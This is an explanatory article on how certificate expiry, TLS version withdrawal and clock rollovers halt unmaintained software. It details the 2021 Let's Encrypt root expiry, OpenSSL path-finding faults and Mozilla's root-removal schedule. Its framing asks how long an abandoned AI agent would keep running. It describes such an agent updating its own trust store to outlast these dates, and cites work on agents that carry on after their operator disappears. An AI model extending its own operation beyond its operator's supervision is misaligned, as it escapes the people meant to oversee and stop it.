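# When dates stop unmaintained software: certificate expiry, protocol removal and clock rollovers, and which of them would halt an abandoned AI agent

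## How a date can stop a program that nobody has changed

A hard clock is a software failure whose date or deadline somebody can know, or at least estimate, in advance. For example, the certificate that proves a server's identity may expire, server operators may switch off an old encryption protocol, or a counter that stores the time may reach the largest number it can hold.

Most hard clocks pass with little notice because the people who maintain software install an update before the date. Unmaintained software still runs, but nobody updates or repairs it, so it reaches each date as its last maintainer left it. Each part of a system has a freeze date, which is the date of its last update. One machine can have several freeze dates because the operating system, the libraries and the program itself often come from different suppliers.

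The same dates also affect AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions and then carry them out. An abandoned agent is one that keeps running after its operator has stopped supervising and maintaining it. Lack of money, hardware faults and these fixed dates all put some limit on how long it can run.

A program whose files never change can work on Monday and fail on Tuesday because the files determine only part of what it does. A running program also reads the machine's clock and exchanges messages with other computers, and both of these change while the files stay the same. An ordinary secure connection to a server depends on both.

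### An HTTPS connection in order

HTTPS is the encrypted form of HTTP, the protocol through which browsers and most programs that use internet services make requests to servers. Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts the connection and proves the server's identity. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* sets out the current rules. Rescorla (2026) wrote it for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Before sending any useful data, the two machines go through an opening exchange called the handshake.

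The client, the program that opens the connection, starts by sending a list of the TLS versions it can use, with its preferred version first, along with the encryption methods it supports. The server may pick only a version from that list. If it supports none of them, it closes the connection with a "protocol_version" error. An old client sends the same list every year, and the connection works until the server's operator disables the last version on that list.

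Next the server sends its certificate chain. A certificate is a short document that ties a name, such as a web address, to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the match, signs it. The server's own certificate comes first in the chain, and each later one certifies the one before it. The chain leads to a root certificate, which the authority has signed with its own key. No higher authority vouches for a root, so the client keeps a trust store, a list of the roots it already trusts.

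The trust store reaches the machine by another route, usually with the operating system, a browser or a programming library. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the IETF's standard for checking certificates, requires a "trustworthy out-of-band procedure" for delivering this information, meaning a channel other than the connection being checked. A server may therefore leave the root out of the chain it sends. It also cannot repair an old client's trust store, because if servers could add roots, any impostor could add one too. On an unmaintained machine, the trust store stays as it was on the freeze date.

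The client now tests the chain. The inputs to Cooper's procedure include the chain, the name and key of a trusted root, and the current date and time, which in practice the client takes from the machine's clock. Working from the root down to the server's certificate, the client confirms four things about each certificate:

- the signature is genuine, given the key of the authority that issued the certificate;
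- the current time falls within the certificate's validity period;
- the issuer has not revoked it, which means cancelled it early;
- the issuer's name matches the name on the certificate above.

A single failure anywhere rejects the whole chain.

Two fields, notBefore and notAfter, set a certificate's validity period to the second. Because every certificate in the chain must be valid at the same time, the chain works only from the latest notBefore to the earliest notAfter. If the server's certificate expires in March and the one above it expires four years later, the chain stops being valid in March. Normally the server's staff install a new certificate before then, and the client keeps working without any change.

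Cooper excludes a self-signed root from the sequence of certificates whose dates the client must test, but lets applications add their own restrictions. Clients can therefore differ in how they treat an expired root that is still in the trust store. This mattered in 2021, when a root that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt relied on expired.

If the certificate check fails, the connection ends, with no slower or weaker one to fall back on. The IETF standard requires both sides to close the connection immediately after a fatal error and send nothing more. It has separate errors for a certificate outside its validity period ("certificate_expired") and for a chain that doesn't lead to a root the client trusts ("unknown_ca"). Because "certificate_expired" also covers a certificate that is not valid yet, a machine whose clock is several years behind can reject a server whose certificate is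 valid.

A program may keep working for a short while after its server's certificate expires, then fail when it next has to make a full handshake. The handshake happens when a connection opens, so a connection that is already open can continue past the expiry date. A client can also resume contact with a server using a key left over from an earlier connection. In that case the server sends no certificate, though each key lasts a week at most.

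### Unix time and counters that fill up

To compare a date in a certificate with the current time, a machine needs a way to store the current time. Many systems use Unix time, the number of seconds since 00:00:00 UTC on 1 January 1970. It leaves out leap seconds, so every day is exactly 86,400 seconds long and the arithmetic is easy. The first moment of 2026 came 20,454 days after the starting point, so its Unix time is 20,454 × 86,400, or 1,767,225,600.

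The program has to store that number, and programmers commonly give it a fixed number of binary digits, or bits, when they write the software. A counter of *n* bits can hold 2ⁿ different values. If it starts at zero and goes up by one every *u* seconds, it reaches its highest value after (2ⁿ − 1) × *u* seconds. One step later it may return to its lowest value, which is called a rollover. Software that reads the counter then gets a date far in the past, and any date comparison that relies on it can go wrong.

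A 32-bit count of seconds covers about 136 years. Many systems use half of that range for times before 1970, so the count reaches its limit in 2038, about 68 years after 1970. A 64-bit count divided the same way lasts about 292 billion years.

Rollovers also affect dates that are not stored as binary counters. One of the two date formats that Cooper allows in certificates stores only two digits of the year. Software must read 50 to 99 as 1950 to 1999 and 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049, so in this format the year after 2049 is 1950. To avoid this, the standard requires certificate authorities to use the other format, which has four-digit years, for dates from 2050 on, but this helps only software that can read the longer format.

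Not every fixed-width counter is a hard clock, either. TLS divides data into small records and numbers them with a 64-bit counter, which returns to zero for each new connection or key. At a million records a second, the counter would take more than 500,000 years to fill. Even so, the IETF standard requires software to change keys or close the connection before the counter wraps. Whether a counter is a hard clock depends on its width, how fast it rises, and whether anything resets it.

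### Three kinds of hard clock

A date can stop an unchanged program in three ways. A certificate its connection relies on can reach its written expiry date, a protocol it connects with can be withdrawn, or a clock counter it uses can roll over. Who or what sets the date differs in each case, which affects how well anyone can know it in advance.

A written date is an expiry date inside a certificate or a key. Anyone with a copy of the certificate can read its notAfter date, which is exact to the second, years ahead. The date is an upper limit, because the issuer can revoke the certificate earlier. Some certificates effectively have no expiry date. Cooper recommends a notAfter of 31 December 9999 for devices that need one certificate for their whole working life. But an issuer that will not keep track of the certificate for that long must make sure that no valid chain to it remains once tracking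 stops, for instance by letting the authority's own certificate expire. In that case, the relevant expiry date is in a certificate further up the chain.

A withdrawal happens when someone else stops providing something the program needs. For example, server operators remove an old TLS version, a certificate authority moves its customers to a root that old trust stores lack, or a company closes a service. The date isn't stored anywhere on the unmaintained machine, so it has to be estimated from what the other parties have announced and how long similar withdrawals took. The result is more often a range of years than a specific day.

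TLS 1.0 and 1.1 have no single shutoff date. A better version replaced both in 2008, but the IETF did not formally forbid their use until March 2021, when *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (Moriarty and Farrell, 2021) prohibited software from negotiating either. Moriarty and Farrell accepted that some working systems might support nothing newer and warned that those systems would lose contact with anyone who followed the new rule. They left operators to weigh that loss against the security risk when deciding how fast to move, so an old client loses its servers one at a time as each operator drops the old versions.

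A clock rollover happens when a counter passes the last moment it can represent. The counter's starting point, width and unit determine that moment exactly, and no company or standards body can postpone it for software already in place. The counters can be hard to find, because a program may store the time correctly in one place and copy it into a narrower field somewhere else, and its documentation may mention neither.

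One failure can also involve more than one of these kinds. As the expiry date written in a root certificate approaches, the authority may start issuing certificates under a newer root. A client without the newer root then fails because of a withdrawal, possibly well before the old root expires, so the old root's notAfter date would be too late as a prediction of the failure.

### Two agents, and what counts as a stop

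An AI agent runs in a loop. Its program assembles a text containing the agent's instructions, a record of what has happened so far and a list of available tools, then sends it to a language model. This step is the model call. The model replies with either a finished answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command, fetching a web page or sending a message. The program carries out the request, which is the tool call, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The model produces only text, so it affects the machine or the internet only when the program acts on that text.

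An agent's loop needs resources to keep running. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the running costs as model use, external tools, computing and storage, transaction fees, and waste from failed attempts. The paper is about more independent agents that could earn their own money and so carry on if their operator "loses interest or disappears". According to the paper, an ordinary agent relies on a human sponsor for its accounts, computing and means of payment, and cancelling its credentials is enough to halt it. But an abandoned agent can run without earning anything for as long as a prepaid account, a forgotten subscription or an office power socket supplies it.

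Two versions of the abandoned agent are enough to compare the effects of different dates. The first, the hosted-model agent, runs on one machine, perhaps a rented server, and calls a language model over the internet. Each turn of its loop needs an HTTPS connection to the company that runs the model. To connect, the machine must share a TLS version with the company's server, have a suitable root certificate in its trust store and have a roughly correct clock. The company must also still accept the agent's access key and offer the model it requests.

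The self-hosted agent runs its language model on the same machine as its program or on the same local network. Its model calls never cross the internet, so the operator may have set them up without TLS. If the operator did use TLS, they may well have made the certificate themselves, and only they would have renewed it before it expired. The agent's tools can still depend on remote servers as much as any other agent's.

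An outright stop is a failure after which the agent can no longer call a model and act on the reply. Suppose both agents lack a root certificate that most of the web, including the model company, has come to depend on. The hosted-model agent stops outright because it cannot reach its model, even though its process may stay in memory for years and retry every minute. The self-hosted agent is only degraded, because it loses the web pages and services behind that root but can still generate a command and run it on its own machine. If its operator had given it only remote tools, all behind the missing root, it would also stop outright, because it could call its model but not act on the reply. The same date can therefore stop one copy of the software and only degrade another copy that has different tools.

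A date stops an abandoned agent outright only if nobody is going to make the repair it needs. If the model company forgets to renew its own certificate, for example, the outage is temporary. Every client fails until the company's staff install a new certificate, and then the abandoned agent resumes along with the other clients.

The agent itself might make the repair. Qu and colleagues describe a future agent that updates its own code as its surroundings change, although they list reliable self-modification as an unsolved problem. An agent with enough access to its machine might install a new trust store, and to that extent its software would no longer be unmaintained. The hosted-model agent would have to do this before the date, because afterwards it would have no model to plan the repair with. The self-hosted agent could still call its model after losing the web, so it could start the repair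 late if it still had a way to get the missing files.

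## What broke when the Let's Encrypt root expired in 2021

On 30 September 2021, at 14:01:15 UTC, a root certificate called DST Root CA X3 expired. It belonged to IdenTrust, a certificate authority, but many old devices needed it to reach sites that used Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates. Let's Encrypt had announced that it served nearly 192 million websites, according to Dark Reading's *Companies Face Issues as Let's Encrypt Root Certificate Expires* (2021). Let's Encrypt had been warning people about the expiry since April 2019, but a good deal still broke, much of it in places nobody had been worrying about.

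### Why Let's Encrypt needed another authority's root

Old clients may not trust a new certificate authority, because operating systems and browsers take years to accept its root and people take even longer to install the versions that include it. New authorities usually get around this with a cross-signature, in which an older authority already in the trust stores also signs the new authority's key (Hoffman-Andrews, 2020, *Standing on Our Own Two Feet*). One key can appear in several certificates, each with its own signer and expiry date, and a client can follow whichever one leads to a root it has.

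When Let's Encrypt launched in 2015, IdenTrust cross-signed its intermediate certificates, which sit between a site's certificate and the root. Let's Encrypt also created its own root, ISRG Root X1, which many software makers accepted around 2016. Software not updated since then lacked this root, most notably Android before version 7.1.1.

Let's Encrypt wanted to move to its own root well before the old one expired. In updates to its announcement (Let's Encrypt, 2019), it postponed the move to 29 September 2020 and then to 11 January 2021, because too few Android devices had the new root. In September 2020, 33.8% of Android devices were too old for it, though large sites estimated the affected traffic at around 1–5%. That November, Hoffman-Andrews wrote that another cross-signature seemed unlikely, because an authority that cross-signs another becomes responsible for everything the other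 does.

Six weeks later, Aas and Gable (2020), in *Extending Android Device Compatibility for Let's Encrypt Certificates*, announced that IdenTrust had agreed to provide a three-year signature, this time on ISRG Root X1 itself. Predictions of when old Android phones would lose access to these sites were therefore about three years too early if they relied on the November post. That post also gave the old root's expiry as 1 September 2021, four weeks too early, so it is safer to take such dates from the certificate than from an announcement.

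The new signature changed the chain that most sites sent. In the chains below, which Let's Encrypt published on its forum, R3 is the intermediate and each arrow runs from a signer to the certificate it signed:

- **Default until 3 May 2021:** site certificate ← R3 ← DST Root CA X3
- **Default from 4 May 2021 (the long chain):** site certificate ← R3 ← ISRG Root X1 ← DST Root CA X3
- **Alternative on request (the short chain):** site certificate ← R3 ← ISRG Root X1

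### 29 September: the expired intermediate

R3 existed as two certificates with the same key. IdenTrust had signed one with DST Root CA X3, and Let's Encrypt had signed the other with ISRG Root X1. The IdenTrust version expired first, on 29 September 2021 at 19:21:40 UTC.

Many servers were sending a new site certificate together with the old R3, so their chains stopped being valid at 19:21:40. *Lessons From An Internet Outage* (2021), by the website-monitoring company Catchpoint, describes a "tsunami of alerts" at the company at that moment. The old R3's expiry should not have affected anyone because, as Scott Helme, a British security researcher who tracked both expiries, pointed out, Let's Encrypt certificates last 90 days. Every certificate issued before 4 May had therefore expired by 2 August, and each replacement came with the new R3.

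Fully updated clients failed too, including the latest versions of iOS and macOS. Helme's copy of Chrome on Windows 10 still connected because it found the valid R3 certificate elsewhere. Clients can download the certificate from an address given in the chain or keep their own stock of intermediates, but few do. The browser's error message suggested that the site's own certificate had expired, and many people told the affected organisations that it had.

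Helme could explain only some of the stale chains. On Microsoft's web server, IIS, the old R3 apparently stayed in use until somebody restarted the server. Faults listed in a later post by Let's Encrypt (2023) may explain some of the others. Some programs that fetch certificates for web servers never downloaded the chain, some used a hard-coded one, and some downloaded it only the first time.

The repair was easy, but only the server's staff could make it. Most organisations renewed their certificates and installed the chain that came with them, so unmaintained clients lost service only temporarily. An unmaintained server was worse off. If Helme's arithmetic is right, every affected server had already renewed at least once since May without switching to the new R3, so another automatic renewal would probably not have helped.

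### 30 September: what each client did with the expired root

DST Root CA X3 expired nearly nineteen hours later. If a server correctly sends the long chain after that, the client receives the site's certificate, R3 and the cross-signed copy of ISRG Root X1. Whether it accepts the site's certificate depends on its trust store and on how its software searches for a path to a trusted root.

A client without ISRG Root X1 in its trust store can follow the chain only to DST Root CA X3, so it rejects the chain if it checks the root's expiry date. Firefox before version 50 behaved this way. Beurdouche (2021), in *Expiration of IdenTrust "DST Root CA X3"*, told Mozilla's developers that Firefox checks the dates of its roots and that version 50 had added ISRG Root X1 in November 2016. He sent this the day before the expiry and said the team had noticed it "quite recently". Helme's list of clients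 that would break also included macOS before 10.12.1 and iOS before 10.

OpenSSL 1.0.2 failed even with the right root in its trust store. OpenSSL is a library that many programs use for TLS, and version 1.0.2 looked for a path in this order:

1. It took the site's certificate and found R3 among the certificates from the server.
2. It looked for R3's issuer, ISRG Root X1, and again took the server's copy, which carried IdenTrust's signature.
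3. It looked for the issuer of that copy and found DST Root CA X3 in its own trust store.
4. It checked the dates on this path, found the expired root and reported an expired certificate.

At the second step, older versions of OpenSSL could have stopped at the ISRG Root X1 in their own trust store, but they didn't go back to try that path after the first one failed. OpenSSL 1.1.0 had fixed this more than four years earlier, according to a Let's Encrypt compatibility notice, which lists the same fault in LibreSSL before 3.2.0 and GnuTLS before 3.6.14. A contributor to the forum's *Help thread for DST Root CA X3 expiration (September 2021)* thought that probably more than two dozen TLS implementations for embedded devices had it too.

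Old Android phones had no copy of ISRG Root X1 but kept working. Cooper's standard makes checking a root's own dates optional, and Aas and Gable explain that Android's developers chose not to check them. The phones therefore accepted the long chain up to DST Root CA X3 even though that root had expired. They still checked the dates on the certificates below the root, including IdenTrust's signature on ISRG Root X1, so the chain would work only until that signature expired on 30 September 2024.

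| Client | Path it followed with the long chain | Long chain after 30 September 2021 | Short chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current browser, with ISRG Root X1 | site ← R3 ← ISRG Root X1 in its own trust store | Works | Works |
| Firefox before 50, without ISRG Root X1 | site ← R3 ← cross-signed ISRG Root X1 ← DST Root CA X3 (expired) | Fails | Fails |
| OpenSSL 1.0.2, with both roots | site ← R3 ← cross-signed ISRG Root X1 ← DST Root CA X3 (expired) | Fails | Works |
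| Android before 7.1.1, without ISRG Root X1 | site ← R3 ← cross-signed ISRG Root X1 ← DST Root CA X3 (expiry ignored) | Works until 30 September 2024 | Fails |

The certificate chain that kept old Android phones connected also made connections from OpenSSL 1.0.2 clients fail. A site normally sends all its visitors the same chain, so its operator had to choose between the two groups, and Let's Encrypt made the Android-compatible chain the default. An OpenSSL 1.0.2 client could therefore reach one Let's Encrypt site but not another, depending on which chain each operator had picked.

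### The three workarounds for OpenSSL 1.0.2

OpenSSL published three workarounds, and each needed a different person to do something.

The administrator of the client machine could delete DST Root CA X3 from the trust store and add ISRG Root X1 if it was missing. The library could then no longer complete a certificate chain to the old root, so it used the newer one. According to OpenSSL, the only downside was that somebody had to change every affected machine.

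A program's developer could switch on an option called "trusted first", which made OpenSSL look in the trust store before using the server's certificates. Users could rarely do this because most programs had no setting for it. OpenSSL also planned a release, 1.0.2zb, that people could build with the option on by default, but only for premium support customers.

Each server's operator could send the short chain. This helped every OpenSSL 1.0.2 client that had ISRG Root X1, without any change to the client, but it cut off the old Android phones.

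Only the change on the server could get unmaintained software working again. The client's owner, if it still had one, could ask for the change but could not make it. Sometimes the server's operator could not fix the problem either. Keygen's *Expired TLS Certificate Errors* (2021), a notice from a software-licensing service, told customers that the problem was "currently out of our control" and that they had to update their older clients.

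### Which services failed

Working from reports as they came in, Helme listed Cisco Umbrella, Palo Alto and Monday.com as apparently affected by the R3 expiry, and Shopify, Xero, Heroku, Netlify, Cloudflare, DigitalOcean and Amazon Web Services (AWS) as apparently affected by the root expiry. SecurityWeek's *Expired Let's Encrypt Root Certificate Causes Problems for Many Companies* cautions that some of the companies never confirmed a problem and that in some cases the fault seemed to lie with another company's service.

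The causes are uncertain too. Helme listed the security company Fortinet under R3, but PortSwigger's *Back on the chain gang* quotes Fortinet, which said its devices checked the whole chain and rejected it at the root, DST Root CA X3. Fortinet then removed that root from the devices' certificate store, but this didn't solve the problem, because the certificates also contain an address for downloading the issuer's certificate.

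Some of the failures were false alarms. Google Cloud Monitoring reported all servers with Let's Encrypt certificates as down. StatusCake (2021), another monitoring service, found that its checking machines lacked the new root, and took about ten hours to fix the fault. In these cases the websites were working, but the monitoring program could no longer connect to them. Microsoft's Azure Application Gateway, which passes visitors' requests on to customers' servers, also stopped connecting to servers with these certificates. Helme counted both this and the Google failure as real outages.

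All of these were current products with paid staff. Helme told PortSwigger that old or badly configured software, mainly OpenSSL, seemed to be behind the Google and AWS failures and probably Microsoft's. He was judging from outside, but there is better evidence for Amazon. AWS lists both versions of Amazon Linux among the systems at risk, along with Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7, Ubuntu 16.04, Debian 8 and anything older in those families. Tumbleson (2021), in *Servers Dying (Sept 30, 2021)*, describes running servers on Amazon Linux 2, which still came with OpenSSL 1.0.2 by default nearly two years after that version became obsolete. Amazon took roughly nine hours to release an update, which only had to remove the expired root.

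Red Hat had prepared the same fix in advance, on 14 September, according to the change log reproduced in cPanel's *DST Root CA X3 Expiration and Let's Encrypt*. Two machines with the same old version of OpenSSL could therefore behave differently after the expiry, depending on whether someone had installed one small package in the last two weeks of September. When the trust store was last updated mattered more here than when OpenSSL was last updated.

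But removing a root early can cause failures sooner. HetrixTools (2021) saw certificate errors increase on 24 September, six days before the expiry, because Ubuntu had already removed the old root from the company's monitoring machines. Any site whose chain led only to that root immediately failed on those machines, even though all its certificates were still valid.

In several cases the expiry also blocked the means of repair. TuxCare's *How Let's Encrypt certificate changes affect Live Patching Customers* (2021) reports that KernelCare, a service that patches Linux machines while they run, lost contact with customers' CentOS 7 machines. Sobolev (2021), in *Let's Encrypt DST Root CA X3 cert CA expiration 30th/Sept*, wrote that most of his company's software update routines "jammed up" until the staff found a workaround. AWS warned that affected servers could not obtain or renew Let's Encrypt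 certificates, which last 90 days, so a web server with this fault would also have lost its own visitors within that time.

A program that never restarts may not pick up a fix that is already installed on its machine. In *Azure Web App unable to connect to services using Lets Encrypt SSL*, a question on Microsoft's support site, a customer got outgoing connections working again by moving to a newer version of the programming language PHP. The customer suspected that a restart would have been enough, because the service had been running non-stop for months. If so, the program was using older settings than those installed on the machine, and its effective freeze date was the day it last started.

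### The AddTrust expiry of May 2020

The path-finding fault had already caused trouble sixteen months earlier. AddTrust External CA Root, a twenty-year-old root from the certificate authority Sectigo, expired on 30 May 2020. It had cross-signed a newer root, USERTrust, and some servers were still sending that cross-signature. Ayer (2020), in *Fixing the Breakage from the AddTrust External CA Root Expiration*, found that browsers ignored the cross-signature and went directly to USERTrust. Programs that used OpenSSL 1.0.x or GnuTLS followed it to the expired root and failed. APT, the tool that installs updates on Debian and Ubuntu, used GnuTLS. Roku and Stripe were among the companies affected.

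In 2020, server operators could stop sending the expired cross-signature, and Ayer's company had begun phasing it out more than a year ahead. The choice was harder in 2021 because many operators had a reason to keep sending a chain that ended at an expired root: old Android phones depended on it.

Böck reported in *Expired AddTrust certificate causes trouble* (2020) that GnuTLS released a corrected version soon after the AddTrust expiry, and that most Linux distributions applied the correction to the older versions they shipped. Yet many programs still had path-finding faults when he wrote *Expiration of DST Root CA causes problems with Let's Encrypt certificates* (2021). Old libraries remained in use even though the smaller AddTrust expiry had publicly exposed the problem and repair instructions had been published.

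### What happened to old Android in 2024

Let's Encrypt decided not to extend the cross-signature again. Over about three years, the share of Android devices that trusted ISRG Root X1 had risen from 66% to 93.9%, and dropping the cross-signature would cut costs and make the certificate data in each handshake over 40% smaller. The rise probably came more from people buying newer phones than from old phones getting the root. Phones that stayed on Android versions before 7.1.1 still did not trust the root in 2023.

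Let's Encrypt made the short chain the default on 8 February 2024 and planned to withdraw the long chain altogether on 6 June. The cross-signature expired on 30 September 2024 at 18:14:03 UTC, according to Cloudflare's *Let's Encrypt Root CA Expiration* (2024). Let's Encrypt expected hardly anyone to notice the expiry, because servers would have switched to the short chain as they renewed their certificates over the preceding months. An old phone would therefore have lost access to most of these sites one at a time, before the cross-signature expired.

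According to a reply in the forum thread *Support for Android 5.x/6.x/7.x after DST Root CA X3 expiration*, a phone might have saved the cross-signature from an earlier connection and kept using it after servers stopped sending it, but only until it expired. After that, an old phone needed another source of trust. Its owner could install Firefox, which has its own trust store, or an app's developer could add the new root to the app. A site's operator could also switch to a different certificate authority, which required no change to the phone.

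Cloudflare (2024), which carries traffic for many websites, found in March 2024 that 2.96% of the Android requests it handled came from devices that would be affected. That is about half the 6.1% of devices that Let's Encrypt's figure implies. Cloudflare measured several months later and counted requests rather than devices, and old phones may also be used less.

The same change should have fixed some of the software that failed in 2021. An OpenSSL 1.0.2 client with ISRG Root X1 in its trust store works with the short chain, which most servers sent from 2024. An unattended machine could therefore have lost access to Let's Encrypt sites for nearly three years and then regained it. We don't know whether this happened, because nobody was monitoring such machines to report it.

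### Failures that nobody counted

Nobody knows how many clients failed in 2021. Helme's lists contain companies whose staff or customers publicly reported a problem, and they don't show how many similar companies had no trouble. The AddTrust expiry also lacks a full count. Sectigo's *May 30 AddTrust Root Expiration Explained* (2020) describes the affected users as "a small minority" but says a full inventory would not be possible. Its examples include office copiers that had received no firmware update since before mid-2015.

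A website's ordinary visitor log doesn't help much either, because a client normally identifies its browser or device in the HTTP request, which it never sends if it rejects the certificate. Let's Encrypt's best suggestion to site operators in 2024 was to watch for a sudden drop in visits from Android, but this method works only for a kind of client that used to visit in large numbers.

Let's Encrypt had predicted that the OpenSSL fault would mostly affect internet-connected devices whose manufacturers no longer updated them, but hardly any appear in the lists of what failed. They may have kept working because they never contacted a site with a Let's Encrypt certificate, or they may have failed in large numbers without anyone noticing. The public reports fit either explanation.

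## Working out how long a frozen trust store will keep working

An unmaintained client may become unable to connect to a server years before the root certificate expires, and occasionally it keeps working after an updated client has failed. A better estimate than the root's expiry date starts from when the client's trust store was frozen and which certificate chain the server sends, then allows for the changes that the certificate authority has planned.

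### Finding the freeze date

One machine can hold several trust stores. Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora each install a system-wide store through the ca-certificates package. Firefox has its own. Many Python programs use certifi, a package with a copy of Mozilla's list of roots. A container image (a program packed together with the files it needs) often includes its own store too. The relevant freeze date is that of the store the program actually opens. The download tool curl prints the location of its store in verbose mode. In Python, `certifi.where()` gives the location of certifi's store and `certifi.__version__` gives its version.

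The trust store package's version number often contains a date. In the forum thread *Chain validation issues with YE/YR under Linux distributions*, a user compared current Linux systems in 2026 and found version 20260223 (23 February 2026) on Ubuntu 26.04 but 20250419 (19 April 2025) on Debian 13.5. APNIC's *The delicate art of cryptographic maintenance* (2026), a post on the Asia-Pacific internet registry's blog, also reports that Debian had not updated this package since early 2025. Someone could have installed every Debian update in the summer of 2026 and still had a trust store more than a year old, so the date of the last update check does not establish the freeze date.

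A one-day difference in when a trust store was frozen can change which sites it accepts. According to certifi's release history, its maintainers removed the roots of the certificate authority emSign in the version of 18 October 2026 and restored the unaffected ones a day later. A program packaged with the first version will keep rejecting sites that depend on the restored roots.

If the owner left automatic updates on, the system's trust store keeps receiving updates after the owner has gone, and freezes only when the distribution stops supporting that release. A machine abandoned in 2026 with five years of support left could end up with a trust store from 2031.

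But system updates don't reach a copy of certifi in a program's own folder, or the store inside a container image. A container that restarts from the same image still has the old store. A program that never restarts may also keep using the roots it loaded when it started, as the owner of one PHP service suspected in 2021.

### The path condition

The next step is to read the certificate chain. Running `openssl s_client -connect HOST:443 -showcerts` lists the certificates a server sends, with the subject and issuer of each. The client's trust store must contain at least one of those issuers as a root. For an agent that uses a hosted model, the first server to test is the model company's.

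If the other checks pass, a connection succeeds at time *t* only if at least one path from the server's certificate to a root meets all of these conditions:

1. The root is in the client's trust store.
2. Every certificate on the path is valid at *t*.
3. The client's software finds the path.

Let *S* be the set of roots in the frozen store and *F(t)* the set of paths the software can find at time *t*. The store works at time *t* only if *F(t)* contains a path *p* whose root is in *S*, with notBefore(*c*) ≤ *t* ≤ notAfter(*c*) for every certificate *c* on *p*. Old Android phones are an exception because they ignore the root's dates.

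A path expires with the first of its certificates, so for a client with several paths the limit is:

latest date = max over paths *p* of (min over certificates *c* on *p* of notAfter(*c*))

This formula usually gives a date only weeks or months away, because the server's own certificate expires first. The server's staff will normally replace that certificate, and the certificate authority will replace its intermediates, so for a long-range estimate it makes sense to leave out both and use only the root and any cross-signature above them. The result is still only an upper limit, and it applies only to the current chain. *F(t)* changes whenever the server sends different certificates, which the client's owner can't control.

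The third condition caused trouble for well-maintained machines in 2026. According to Let's Encrypt's *Upcoming Changes to Let’s Encrypt Certificates*, most of its users would switch on 13 May to certificates issued under two new roots, Root YR and Root YE. No major trust store contained these roots, so each server had to send a cross-signature linking them to an older one. Some servers didn't, including the test site in the forum thread, which sent only its own certificate and an intermediate, so curl rejected it on Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora.

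APNIC's post describes a similar failure at the CIDR Report site, where the certificate bundle lacked an intermediate. The post partly attributes the failure to Debian's old trust store, but a newer store would probably not have helped, because Let's Encrypt had not yet submitted its new roots to trust store maintainers. Cloudflare (2026) found wrongly bundled chains on some of the Let's Encrypt certificates it handles and said it was rebuilding those chains. Such a repair also lets frozen clients connect again if they have the older root.

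### When a server moves to a newer root

Suppose a client has GlobalSign's Root R3 in its store but lacks the newer Root R46. R3 expires on 18 March 2029, according to a list of roots from Google (2017), but the client could lose access to some servers before then. Alibaba Cloud warns users of its storage service that such clients may fail once its servers start sending certificates signed under R46, because the servers will no longer offer a path to any root the client has.

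Software makers can take years to add a root to a particular store after the authority creates it, so a client may lack a root that is older than its own freeze date. The safest check is to search the store for the root itself.

The authority can help old clients by cross-signing its new root with the old one. GoDaddy, for example, is moving from its G2 root to R1 and has cross-signed R1 with G2 so that clients with only G2 can still connect. This works only while servers send the cross-signed certificate and it remains valid.

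An authority can also revoke a cross-signature early. DigiCert scheduled two cross-signed copies of its newer G5 roots for revocation on 15 May 2026, partly to comply with Google Chrome's rules, and told customers who had installed either copy to replace it. A client that checks for revocation could then lose its path to a trusted root even though no certificate in that path has expired.

Some developers "pin" their programs to a particular root or intermediate certificate, so the programs reject any chain that doesn't include it, even one their trust store would accept. DigiCert plans to replace its intermediates about once a year from 15 October 2027. An unmaintained program pinned to one of them could therefore fail soon after a replacement, as servers renew their certificates, even if its trust store has every root it needs.

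### Mozilla's fifteen-year rule

Certificate authorities change roots partly because browser makers limit how long they will trust each one. Mozilla's list is particularly influential because Linux distributions copy it. Each root on the list has "trust bits", which determine whether it is trusted for websites, email or both.

Under Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*, a root loses its websites trust bit once its key is more than 15 years old, regardless of the certificate's expiry date. Mozilla explained that certificate authorities often issue roots for 25 years or more, which it considered too long given how quickly computers improve. It expects about ten years of real use from each root, because a new one takes two or three years to get into the major stores and moving customers to it takes more time.

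Many roots were already too old when the rule began, so Mozilla set a schedule for removing them in stages:

| When the authority created the key | When Mozilla removes trust for websites |
|---|---|
| Before 2006 | 15 April 2025 |
| 2006–2007 | 15 April 2026 |
| 2008–2009 | 15 April 2027 |
| 2010–2011 | 15 April 2028 |
| 2012 to 14 April 2014 | 15 April 2029 |
| 15 April 2014 or later | 15 years after creation |

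The schedule can change. Mozilla says it may revise the dates if an algorithm becomes easier to break, and governments have asked for delays. Wilson (2025), in *Postponement of Removal of Websites Trust Bit for ePKI Root CA*, reported a request from Taiwan, whose government websites were still replacing certificates under a root due for removal that April.

For the April 2026 round, Wilson (2026), in *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)*, listed 14 roots for complete removal and a dozen more that would lose trust for websites. Age was not the only reason, as some authorities had asked for changes themselves. Wilson also gave the replacement for many of the old roots and the first Mozilla release to include it. Four of them show how much the freeze date matters:

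| Old root | Replacement | First Mozilla release with the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| DigiCert Global Root CA | DigiCert Global Root G2 | July 2014 |
| Certigna | Certigna Root CA | December 2018 |
| COMODO Certification Authority | Sectigo R46 or E46 | July 2023 |
| SwissSign Gold CA – G2 | SwissSign RSA TLS Root CA 2022 – 1 | July 2025 |

A copy of Mozilla's store frozen at the end of 2020 has the first two replacements but not the other two. When a site moves from the old COMODO root to Sectigo R46, a client using that copy can no longer verify the site's certificate unless the server sends a suitable cross-signature. Going by the dates, Debian's store of April 2025 would also lack the SwissSign replacement. Wilson advised sites that still need to reach out-of-date clients to serve cross-signed chains that work for both old and new clients.

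The next round, on 15 April 2027, covers 19 roots. They include GlobalSign R3, GoDaddy's G2 and USERTrust RSA, which belongs to Sectigo.

A frozen client never receives these removals. If its store dates from 2024, it will still accept old roots that Mozilla dropped in 2025. But most websites need to work in current browsers, so their operators have to move to a newer root before the removal, and the frozen client then has to validate the new chain.

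Authorities usually start this move well before the deadline. DigiCert changed its default from its first-generation roots to G2 in March 2023, about three years before Mozilla and Chrome dropped the old ones. GlobalSign (2024) said it would stop issuing website certificates from its oldest root on 14 March 2024, 13 months before the Mozilla deadline.

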